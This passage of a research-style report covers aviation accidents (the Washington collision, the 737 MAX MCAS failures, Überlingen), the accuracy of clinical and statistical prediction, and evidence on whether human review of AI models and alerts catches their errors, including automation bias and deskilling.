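Other local habits made the airport more dangerous. The tower's operations manager testified that controllers would "just make it work" when there was too much traffic. Planes often arrived too close together to leave room for departures, so controllers asked some crews to switch to runway 33, as they did on the night of the collision. Controllers also relied heavily on pilots' own visual separation, which a former manager said the tower used "99% of the time" for helicopters and planes.

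This kept traffic moving but hid the extent of the problem from people who might have reduced the traffic. In 2023 the regional radar facility asked to cut the limit on arrivals to runway 1 in good weather from 36 an hour to 32. The tower's operations manager said district management called the request "too political".

An Army instructor told investigators about a shortcut that had developed in visual separation. The instructor sometimes reported a distant plane in sight before seeing it, to avoid being told to wait. The instructor expected to find the plane a few seconds later and knew that it was not yet a threat. But controllers took such a reply to mean that the pilot had identified the right aircraft. The NTSB thinks the instructor on the accident flight had probably developed the same habit. It calls the wider drift from the rules normalization of deviance, Vaughan's term from the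 Challenger case.

Some unwritten practices protected people but made the hazard harder to see. Controllers often held helicopters back when a plane was landing on runway 33, though no procedure required it. One experienced Army pilot had flown Route 4 about 200 times and met traffic for that runway on fewer than ten of those flights. Controllers told him to wait each time, and it had "never even crossed his mind" that the two paths might conflict. Most of the Army pilots investigators interviewed wrongly believed that staying below 200 feet would keep them clear of landing planes.

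Controllers watched both helicopter and airplane traffic and could see where the two met, while a helicopter pilot saw one flight at a time. An organisation that had asked the most experienced people whether Route 4 was safe would have received conflicting answers, which it could have resolved by checking them against the glide path and the radar data.

In 2023, the tower also stopped requiring supervisors to log when they combined the helicopter and main control positions, and in 2024 it stopped requiring them to record why. On the day of the collision, the positions were separate for only about an hour and 20 minutes. The NTSB believes that having to write down a reason had encouraged supervisors to consider the risk of combining the positions. The log would also have let analysts check whether close encounters were more common when one person did both jobs.

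### Recommendations and changes since

The NTSB found that the probable causes of the accident included the FAA's placement of the route, its failure to review the route and the available data, and its failure to act on recommendations. The NTSB issued 50 new recommendations, several about safety data.

It asked the FAA to define close encounters objectively and publish a database of where they happen. Analysts could then compare airports and track changes over time without depending on who files reports or how a reviewer judges them. The definition would still need to account for visual separation, or the database would mix routine passes with dangerous ones.

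The NTSB also wants the FAA to notify everyone involved soon after a near midair collision or a resolution advisory. Helicopters without TCAS receive no warning when they trigger an advisory in a plane, so their operators often do not know about it. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning it had been involved in such events. Notification has to be quick because the other aircraft becomes harder to identify as time passes, as the analysts found when they examined the 366 advisories.

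The board recommended that the Army survey pilots to find out why they did not use the reporting systems, and that it set up a programme to monitor helicopter flight data. It also asked the transport department's inspector general to audit how FAA control facilities share safety data with outside organisations, and asked the FAA to correct any failings the audit finds. None of these recommendations is binding.

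The FAA restricted helicopter traffic near the airport immediately after the collision. In February 2025 it reduced arrivals on runway 1 to 30 an hour in good weather, fewer than the radar facility had requested in 2023. It removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from the charts in March and later removed the rest of the route. The revised Washington chart also marks "cautionary areas" where helicopters and planes are concentrated. The working group had proposed similar markings under another name.

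In April 2025 the FAA published an analysis of helicopter routes at other airports, using PDARS, TCAS events and reports of near midair collisions. It planned to review Washington separately, but the NTSB knew of no completed review by January 2026. By then the FAA had finished an internal audit of helicopter charts nationwide. It planned to update the charts by 29 October 2026 and to publish stricter rules for designing and changing helicopter routes in December 2026. It had also announced a single safety management system for the whole agency, meant to help it act faster on lessons from near misses.

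## How well people judge risk and supervise predictions

The tower controllers in Washington and the Army pilots both knew the airspace well, but the controllers recognised the danger on Route 4 and most of the pilots interviewed did not. An organisation that wants experienced people to check a model's predictions needs a way to tell which of their judgements to trust. Researchers have been comparing such judgements with formulas since the 1920s.

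### People against formulas

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published the sociologist Ernest Burgess's study of 3,000 released prisoners. For each prisoner, Burgess took 21 facts, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

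Paul Meehl, who devised the broken-leg example, reviewed about 20 such comparisons in a 1954 book. The statistical method did at least as well as the professionals in every one, according to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996). Meehl had first scored one study for the professionals, but it contained a statistical error. The professionals often had more information. In one study, counsellors predicted students' college grades from interviews, personality tests and an eight-page form, while the formula used only an aptitude test and high school grades. The counsellors matched the formula for women and did worse for men.

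A later search found 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Grove and Meehl counted 64 in which the formula was clearly more accurate, eight in which the professionals were, and 64 in which the two were about equal. A clear difference meant, for example, being right 60 percent of the time instead of 50. The professionals' experience made little difference. Grove, Zald and colleagues put the formulas' average advantage at about 10 percent in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*.

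One reason is that people are inconsistent. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose 861 patients from personality tests and then fitted a formula to each clinician's answers. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It used only the clinician's own weighting of the scores, but applied it the same way every time.

These studies are strong evidence for using a formula where a good one exists. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) lists what a good formula requires: the right variables, an outcome that people can measure reliably, a body of similar cases, and conditions that are unlikely to change. The benefits must also justify the effort of developing it. Safety data often fail these tests because staff do not report incidents, proxies stand in for harm, and disasters are too rare to supply similar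 cases.

### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career demonstrating errors in human judgement, and Gary Klein spent much of his studying experts who judged well under pressure, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but came to agree on when intuition is reliable. They treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue reminds a person of what happened in similar cases. This can work only if the environment is regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and if the person has learned those cues through enough practice with quick and clear feedback.

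Confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt certain.

#### A nurse

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions when they judge whether a baby is developing an infection. Infection produces early signs, a nurse sees many sick babies, and a blood test soon shows whether the nurse was right. Researchers found that experienced nurses could detect some life-threatening infections before the blood test turned positive. The nurses could not at first explain how, but the researchers identified a range of cues by interviewing them using the critical decision method. Some of these cues were missing from the medical literature, and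 a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

Interviews about remembered cases are good for finding cues, but they do not measure how often nurses raise false alarms. The same nurse may be much worse at judging which babies will return to hospital within a month, since news of a return may never reach the ward. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think most professionals have it.

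Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century doctor often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid, and felt their tongues to check. The doctor did not wash between patients and so gave them the disease. A hospital model can mislead its users in a similar way when its predictions change the treatment and therefore the outcome.

#### A controller

Air traffic controllers also have good conditions for learning to judge whether two planes will pass safely. Radar shows them each plane's position, height and speed, and they see the outcome within minutes, many times a shift. This fits the finding that controllers had often dealt with a conflict before the automatic alert sounded.

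Years of experience provide little feedback for judging whether a route will produce a collision in the next 20 years, because almost every crossing ends safely, even on a dangerous route. The Washington working group had radar data as well as intuition.

#### A plant manager

Suppose a manager must decide whether to restart a unit with a faulty level gauge, and each such restart carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an explosion. A manager who approves four restarts a year for 30 years has an 89 percent chance of never seeing an explosion. If the risk were ten times higher, 30 percent of managers would still finish their careers without one, and many of them would regard their record as proof of good judgement.

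A formula trained on the plant's past restarts would be no better, because it would have learned from the same uneventful history. The manager needs an engineering analysis of what the gauge protects against and what else would stop the tower overfilling if the gauge were wrong. Experience still often helps experts recognise when a situation does not fit any pattern they know. If an operator says that a startup looks odd, that is a good reason to stop, even without an explanation.

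Klein also developed the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster and each member spends two minutes writing down why. The leader answers first, then the others do. The exercise makes doubts easier to voice when a team has already committed to a restart, but it gives the manager no estimate of how likely any of the imagined disasters is.

Algorithms have the clearest advantage over people in two settings. When cues are weak, algorithms can find small regularities and apply them consistently. They also do better when cues are so reliable that the right action is almost always obvious, as with driverless airport trains, because people then fail mainly through lapses of attention, which machines avoid.

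### Whether predictions in use have helped

Whether a prediction leads to better care matters more to a patient than its accuracy. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, searched for studies that gave clinicians a model during live care and compared the results with care without it. They found nine, six of them randomised trials. The table lists the four that reported fewer deaths, along with a separate study of Epic's sepsis model.

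| System | Comparison | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|
| TREWS sepsis alert, five hospitals | Alerts that a clinician confirmed within three hours, against those not confirmed by then | 3.3 percentage points fewer |
| COMPOSER sepsis alert, two emergency departments | After launch, against an estimate from earlier trends | 1.9 percentage points fewer |
| Epic sepsis model, one health system | After launch, against a prediction from earlier patients | 1.21% instead of 1.82% |
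| Deterioration alert, 19 hospitals | Hospitals that had the system, against those still waiting | 16% lower, relative to comparison |
| Heart-tracing alert, Taiwan | Randomly chosen patients | 3.6% against 4.3% within 90 days |

#### Sepsis alerts

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, monitored 590,736 patients. The analysis covered the 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it flagged before they received antibiotics. Those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die, after the researchers adjusted for how ill they were. Medical Xpress (2022) reports a larger reduction in mortality, 4.5 percentage points, for patients whom the system also marked as high risk, and notes that several authors had financial ties to Bayesian Health, the company that sells TREWS.

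The comparison does not show what would have happened without TREWS, because every patient in it had an alert. Prompt confirmation could also be associated with survival without causing it. Suppose 1,000 patients have obvious sepsis and a 10 percent risk of death, while another 1,000 have a confusing illness and a 20 percent risk. If clinicians promptly confirm 800 of the obvious cases and 400 of the confusing ones, 13.3 percent of the confirmed patients will die and 17.5 percent of the rest, even if confirmation has no effect on survival. The researchers could adjust for recorded signs of severity, but not fully for how clear a case looked at the bedside. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes the study as a trial that showed reduced mortality, which is more than this design can support.

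Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied the COMPOSER alert in 6,217 patients with sepsis in San Diego. They used data from before its launch to estimate how many patients would have died without it. Mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than that estimate, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 3.5, so the true effect could be large or very small. The method accounts for existing trends and seasonal variation but cannot rule out the effects of other changes that happened at the same time, and the study ran from January 2021 to April 2023, when the pandemic was changing who came to hospital.

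In the COMPOSER results, patients received antibiotics sooner only when the nurse acknowledged the alert and intended to tell a doctor immediately. This makes an effect more plausible, since it is the pattern one would expect if the alert worked through the nurse. However, nurses may also have reacted fastest to the patients who looked sickest.

*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) compared 14,254 hospital stays after Epic's model became visible to staff with predictions based on 86,884 earlier stays. There were about 87 fewer deaths than expected, or a third of all deaths in hospital, which is surprisingly large for an alert about one condition. The later period ran only from late August to 26 December 2024, while the earlier one included a full winter. Recorded sepsis and antibiotic use also fell, so healthier patients may account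 for part of the improvement. The fall in antibiotic use is still some evidence against the concern that alerts would make doctors prescribe antibiotics to everyone.

The 19-hospital study has a better comparison because some hospitals were using the deterioration alert while others in the same organisation were still waiting for it. The researchers estimated that the alert prevented three deaths per 1,000 eligible patients. But the hospitals did not adopt it in random order, and those that adopted it first may have had better computer systems or emergency teams.

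#### Randomised trials

Random allocation deals with these alternative explanations, since chance decides who gets the alert. In an American trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, the alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the other patients. They also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The hospital sent an automatic message to a pharmacist as well as a flag to the doctor, and the trial cannot separate the effects of the two.

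A trial in Thailand found a smaller difference of four minutes, from 50 to 46. Its control group already had an alert based on fixed rules, so the trial tested whether machine learning improves on a simpler alert, not whether having an alert helps. Neither trial had enough patients to show whether sepsis alerts save lives, and faster antibiotics are only a proxy for survival.

The best randomised evidence on deaths comes from a Taiwanese trial of warnings based on heart tracings. A model analysed tracings from 15,965 hospital patients, and doctors received a warning if a patient in the intervention group was at high risk of death. That group had about one fewer death per 140 patients than the control group. The same 39 doctors treated both groups, so anything they learned from the warnings could also have helped the control patients and made the effect look smaller. In another Taiwanese trial,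 a model that checked heart tracings for weak pumping led to more diagnoses but did not change deaths within 30 days.

Taj and colleagues conclude that alerts reliably improve the process of care but that evidence on survival is still limited. Their review also suggests that how the alerts are delivered matters. In the 19-hospital system, specially trained nurses reviewed the scores remotely and called the local emergency team only when concerned, which spared ward staff many false alarms.

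How often staff respond to alerts varies widely between systems. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians entered an evaluation for 89 percent of 31,591 TREWS alerts, 73 percent of them within three hours, and judged that 38 percent of the evaluated alerts were sepsis. At one large health system that used Epic's model, staff acknowledged 13 percent of alerts in 2023. The developers of TREWS had asked clinicians what they wanted and, at their request, delayed the alert until there was a sign of organ damage. The later alerts gave less warning, but clinicians were more willing to answer them.

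#### Workplace inspections

The OSHA study by Johnson, Levine and Toffel provides stronger evidence for the effect of an inspection than for the gain from better targeting. The effect was measured using random allocation, though only among workplaces listed for high injury rates, while the gain was estimated from past records.

The study compared two ways of targeting inspections. One sent inspectors where the model predicted a visit would prevent the most injuries, and the other sent them where it predicted the most injuries. The simpler rule did nearly as well. This result helps an agency that has never randomised its inspections, because it can predict injuries from ordinary records but needs an experiment to estimate the effect of a visit.

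Employers supplied the injury records, so a firm that hid its injuries would move down the list, and more firms might hide them once they knew how OSHA chose its targets. OSHA could test the model by using it to select half of the inspections and choosing the other half as before. It would also need an injury count that did not depend on employers' reports.

### People and models together

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested whether a person and a model do better together than either does alone, using 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks scored on different scales.

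People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The result depended on which was more accurate. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern.

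| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the AI. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI. If this is right, human review is least effective on the tasks where the AI has the greatest advantage.

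The average may not apply directly to a hospital. Many participants were students or online workers, and researchers chose tasks that were convenient to study. Comparison with the better of the person and the AI is also a demanding test, because a hospital often does not know beforehand which will be better for its own patients. If the law requires a doctor to decide, the relevant comparison is with the doctor alone, and in that comparison AI usually helped.

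The experiments also gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis. A typical study had 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

Explanations of the AI's answer were associated with worse results when people got no feedback (0.31 below the better of the person or the AI alone) and better results when they did (0.30 above). The second figure is uncertain and could be slightly negative, and no study had varied feedback alone. Still, the pattern is consistent with Kahneman and Klein's second condition, since people need to find out when the AI was wrong before they can learn when to overrule it.

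#### Diagnosis with language models

A 2024 trial gave 50 American doctors a set of written cases and let half of them use OpenAI's GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Using GPT-4 barely improved their scores even though, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

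Later trials are more favourable to combining doctors with AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites one in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' handling of patient care tasks, and other work suggesting larger gains when doctors receive training or the software supports a structured exchange. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026) tested AMIE, a medical model from Google, with general cardiologists. The cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 percent of its answers. They usually caught them, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall with AMIE than without it. Because the cardiologists counted the fabrications themselves, the 6.5 percent excludes any they failed to notice.

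Written cases favour the model because somebody has already examined the patient and chosen what to write down, whereas a doctor on a ward has to find those facts. At reasoning from given facts, current models are much stronger than GPT-4, which dates from 2023. The pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found implies that, as models improve, giving doctors the final say will reduce accuracy on such tasks by more, unless doctors get better at recognising when to accept the model's answer.

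### When the advice is wrong

Supervisors are there mainly to catch the model's mistakes, and average accuracy is a poor measure of how often they do. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to overlook a problem the system missed, despite other available evidence. Researchers measure it by deliberately giving people wrong advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build the radiologists' confidence. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

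| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists failed to correct more than half of the errors, and they also rejected a good deal of correct advice. If a model were wrong in 20 of 1,000 mammograms and very experienced radiologists responded as they did in the experiment, they would correct about nine errors and introduce about 173 new ones. Their review would improve overall accuracy only if the model were wrong more than 28 percent of the time.

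This calculation probably exaggerates the harm. Radiologists who had worked with an accurate model for months would overrule it less often, and some of the disagreements were between neighbouring categories that might lead to the same care. But radiologists who overruled the model less often would also catch fewer of its errors. A hospital cannot assume that a reviewer will correct the model's mistakes and leave its correct predictions unchanged.

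Experiments with language models have found similar effects. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors advice from ChatGPT on six cases. Half of the doctors received advice with errors planted in three of the cases. They scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the others, although all the doctors had taken 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate its answers.

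*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) is harder to interpret. When a model gave a biased answer, doctors' diagnoses usually stayed the same or got worse on the second attempt, and showing them the model's reasoning did not help. But a doctor who keeps a correct diagnosis after seeing bad advice has done the right thing, so a measure that combines unchanged and worse answers cannot show how many were misled. The odds ratio is also extremely imprecise, with an interval from 6 to over 5,000.

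*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that people are more likely to defer when an answer is hard to check, and that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often. This is a problem for hospitals that hope to use AI to make up for a shortage of specialists, because the remaining staff would be the least able to catch its errors.

### Losing the skill to take over

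In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make the human part of a job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must then watch a process that rarely goes wrong and take over when it does. Bainbridge pointed out that people cannot maintain effective attention for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens, so they will fail at this monitoring.

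Taking over is even harder, because manual skill declines without practice and an operator who has not been controlling the process must work out its current state before acting. The situation is also likely to be unusual and difficult, since the automation would have dealt with an ordinary fault. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little experience on the job.

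*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this kind of decline in four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 but still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the centres introduced AI with those from the three months after.

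Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 unaided examinations before the introduction and in 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age, sex and other factors.

Other explanations are possible. Patients were not randomly assigned to AI, so those examined without it may have differed from earlier patients. The number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. With AI, doctors found adenomas in about 25 percent of examinations, still below the earlier unaided rate. If AI normally helps, this suggests that something besides a loss of unaided skill had changed.

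Three months is also a short time for doctors to lose a skill they had practised for years. They may instead have come to expect the marks on the screen and searched less actively when there were none. That would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but patients examined without AI would be worse off either way. A better study would randomly assign doctors to use AI or not, then test all of them without it at regular intervals.

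### Green's case against required oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world that called for people to supervise algorithms. Drawing on similar evidence, he argued that people cannot do what most of the policies expect of them. He concluded that requiring oversight could do harm, because it reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a system that it could not otherwise justify. When the system fails, the agency and the developer can blame the employee who approved its output.

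Two cases from earlier sections fit parts of this argument. In both, an official could truthfully have said that a person checked the output. Doctors could correct a health system's biased enrolment scores but hardly changed the result. The FAA had people review hundreds of automatic reports of risk near Washington, and the reviewers classified none as a near midair collision.

Green, who did not propose removing people, wanted agencies to show that an algorithm suited a decision, produce evidence that the planned oversight would work, and submit both to public review before using the algorithm. This puts the burden of proof on the agency. A critic could answer that it may also delay useful systems, and that the decisions those systems would replace have seldom faced such a test.

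Defenders of oversight reply that many of the failures come from giving people an impossible job. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that human review exists only in name if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. Reviewers also need training. The evidence for these four conditions is uneven.

People need **time** to judge a risk, and the controller in Washington had only about 20 seconds after the last question to the helicopter crew. Slowing people down seems to help. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that participants followed wrong AI advice less often if they had to wait for it or commit to their own answer first than if they saw it with an explanation. Participants liked having to wait or answer first less, so an employer might face pressure to remove the delay. Extra time does not guarantee scrutiny, as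 with the doctors in Pakistan, who had 75 minutes for six cases.

There is better evidence that people can add to a model's prediction when they have information it lacks. Radiologists diagnosed more accurately when they had a patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use, and emergency doctors' decisions contained information beyond the standard bleeding score. A reviewer who sees only the model's inputs and its answer has much less basis for judging that answer.

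Training appears to help when it includes feedback on real or realistic cases. Experience reduced automation bias among the radiologists but did not remove it, and general instruction about AI did not protect the doctors in Pakistan. Pilots and plant operators can practise rare failures in simulators, which is close to what Bainbridge recommended. Simulators can teach the right response to failures their designers imagined, but they help less with unforeseen ones.

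The evidence on authority comes mainly from cases rather than experiments. Engineers with relevant knowledge advised against launching Challenger, but their managers overruled them. In the 19-hospital study, nurses could send an emergency team to a patient, and deaths fell, although the study cannot separate the effect of their authority from that of the alert or the extra staff. The doctors with the biased enrolment scores showed that authority alone is not enough.

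An organisation can measure whether its reviewers catch errors instead of assuming they will. Airport security services insert images of imaginary weapons into X-rays of real bags and tell screeners straight afterwards whether they noticed. Screeners get practice and feedback as well as a score. A hospital could mix old scans with known errors into a radiologist's work, as long as the software revealed them before anyone acted on the result.

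The test needs a fair number of planted errors. A reviewer who catches 18 out of 20 may be missing anywhere from 1 to 32 percent of the model's mistakes, based on a 95 percent interval. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because reviewers who learn to spot obvious fakes may get excellent scores and still approve a plausible mistake.

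## Choosing between automatic action and human control

Six considerations help decide whether a machine should act alone or leave the decision to a person. One is the time available. A radiologist can take several minutes to question a model's reading of an X-ray, but a pilot flying towards a hillside may have two seconds. The others are whether anyone can undo the action, how much harm acting or not acting would cause, how good the data are, whether they leave out relevant facts, and whether the person could tell if the machine was wrong.

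### How likely an event must be before acting

Let p be the probability of an event, C the cost of a needless intervention and L the loss if the event happens and nobody has intervened. Intervening wastes C whenever nothing would have happened, an average cost of (1 − p) × C. Holding back loses L whenever the event happens, an average of p × L. Intervening is the better choice when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, so p > C/(C + L)

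The hospital in an earlier example treated anyone with more than a one-in-six chance of being sick. It was using this formula with L five times as large as C.

Suppose that a needless shutdown costs a chemical plant $1 million and an explosion would cost $500 million. Shutting down is then worthwhile if the risk of an explosion is above 1/501, or about 0.2 percent. At a risk just above that threshold, only about one shutdown in 500 would prevent an explosion. The policy would still be correct, but operators who had restarted the plant dozens of times for no visible reason might well look for a way to switch the system off.

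The formula assumes that a shutdown always works and creates no danger. If shutdowns prevented only half of explosions, the threshold would double to about 0.4 percent. Restarting the plant afterwards can also be dangerous, and the Texas City refinery exploded during a restart. If each restart had a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing the same $500 million loss, that would add $250,000 to the cost of a needless shutdown and raise the threshold to 0.25 percent. L has to include a value for human lives, which the plant's neighbours may set higher than its owners do.

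The estimate of p can also be wrong. Suppose the true risk is 0.3 percent, but the model learned from records in which staff reported only half of past events. The model then estimates the risk at 0.15 percent, below the 0.2 percent threshold, and the system wrongly takes no action. The plant incurs an expected loss of $1.5 million to avoid an expected cost of about $1 million. If an audit had shown that staff report half of all events, engineers could compensate by acting on estimated risks above 0.1 percent. Under-reporting would do less damage if the true risk were 3 percent, because the estimate of 1.5 percent would still be far above the threshold.

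### When to ask a person first

The threshold determines whether to act, but not who should decide. A person who has to confirm each action will prevent some needless ones. The same person will also respond too late to some real emergencies, or dismiss them. If the person stops a share s of the needless actions and fails in a share m of the real emergencies, asking for confirmation is worthwhile when

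s × (1 − p) × C > m × p × L

Suppose that half of the plant's automatic shutdowns would be needless and that an operator would stop 90 percent of those. With the same costs as before, asking the operator first saves an average of $450,000 each time. This is worthwhile only if the operator fails in fewer than about one in 550 real emergencies, which is a demanding standard for someone who has just heard an alarm.

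The result is very different in a hospital. Suppose missing a sick patient is five times as bad as treating a healthy one, 30 percent of alarms are true, and clinicians reject 80 percent of the false ones. Having a clinician review each alarm is then better than treating every flagged patient automatically, as long as the clinician wrongly rejects fewer than 37 percent of the true alarms.

The other considerations affect the same quantities. A person with less time fails more often, which raises m. A person who knows facts that the machine lacks, or who can recognise a faulty reading, has a higher s, while automation bias lowers it. An action that nobody can undo has a higher C. Poor data make p unreliable, so neither formula can be trusted without an independent check.

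A machine can sometimes take a reversible first step and leave the rest to a person. When a tank's level reading jumps, for example, the inlet pump could stop automatically while the operator decides whether to shut down the whole unit.

### Repeated action on one faulty sensor

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which tended to push its nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If a sensor on the fuselage measured too steep an angle, the software moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel,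 but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds after the pilot released the switches.

On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, though the last few only partly, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a similar fault on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 led to a crash that killed 157.

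Both crews could stop MCAS with two cutout switches between the pilots, which disconnect the stabiliser's motor. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault, used those switches and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew used them too, but the nose was already too far down, and they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. Flight data suggest that they later turned the motor back on, and MCAS acted again.

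The pilots lacked information and time. HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* reports that Indonesian investigators found no mention of MCAS in the flight manual or the crew's training. The faulty sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with messages that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. When Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, it moved the stabiliser without simulating a sensor failure, so the test pilots had none of these distractions. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, in line with FAA guidance, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, but the Lion Air crew took longer.

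The threshold formula shows a further weakness in the design. MCAS improved the aircraft's handling in a situation airliners seldom reach, and pilots had a separate stall warning, so failing to act once would usually have done less harm than acting needlessly and repeatedly. When C is greater than L, the threshold is above 50 percent, and a single sensor that could fail without the software detecting it was not good enough evidence to act on.

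*Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020) describes the changes the agency required. MCAS now compares both sensors. A disagreement shows that one sensor is wrong but not which one, so the software can then leave the aircraft to the pilots. MCAS acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it stops while the pilots still have enough control to raise the nose. The FAA also required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safety must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

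### Two sources of instructions at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. The collision killed 71 people, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

Both aircraft had the collision-avoidance system TCAS, which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft to determine their distance and altitude. When two equipped aircraft converge, their systems coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. TCAS could not move the controls, so each crew had to fly the manoeuvre.

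In the last minute before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Their TCAS then called for a climb, while the Boeing's called for a descent. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out that the system was saying "climb", and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. They kept descending and did not tell the controller about the TCAS instruction, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS and also descended. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

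If both crews had followed TCAS, one would have climbed and the other descended. Without TCAS on either aircraft, the Tupolev would probably have passed below the Boeing, as the controller intended. The collision happened because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller, whose radar did not show the TCAS instructions.

Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, says TCAS instructions take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground. The six considerations support this rule. The crew has seconds to act, TCAS measures the danger directly, and a needless climb of a few hundred feet usually does little harm. A pilot who overrules the system also has no good way to know what the other aircraft will do.

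Pilots are supposed to follow TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, even when it conflicts with a controller's instructions, but they do not always do so. The Swiss Accident Investigation Board's *Final Report no. 2165* describes an incident on 10 June 2011 between a Germanwings Airbus and a business jet, in which one crew obeyed TCAS at first and then went back to following the controller. The aircraft passed 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically. Some newer airliners avoid this problem by letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre, though the pilot can still disconnect the autopilot.

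### Machines that act because people are too slow

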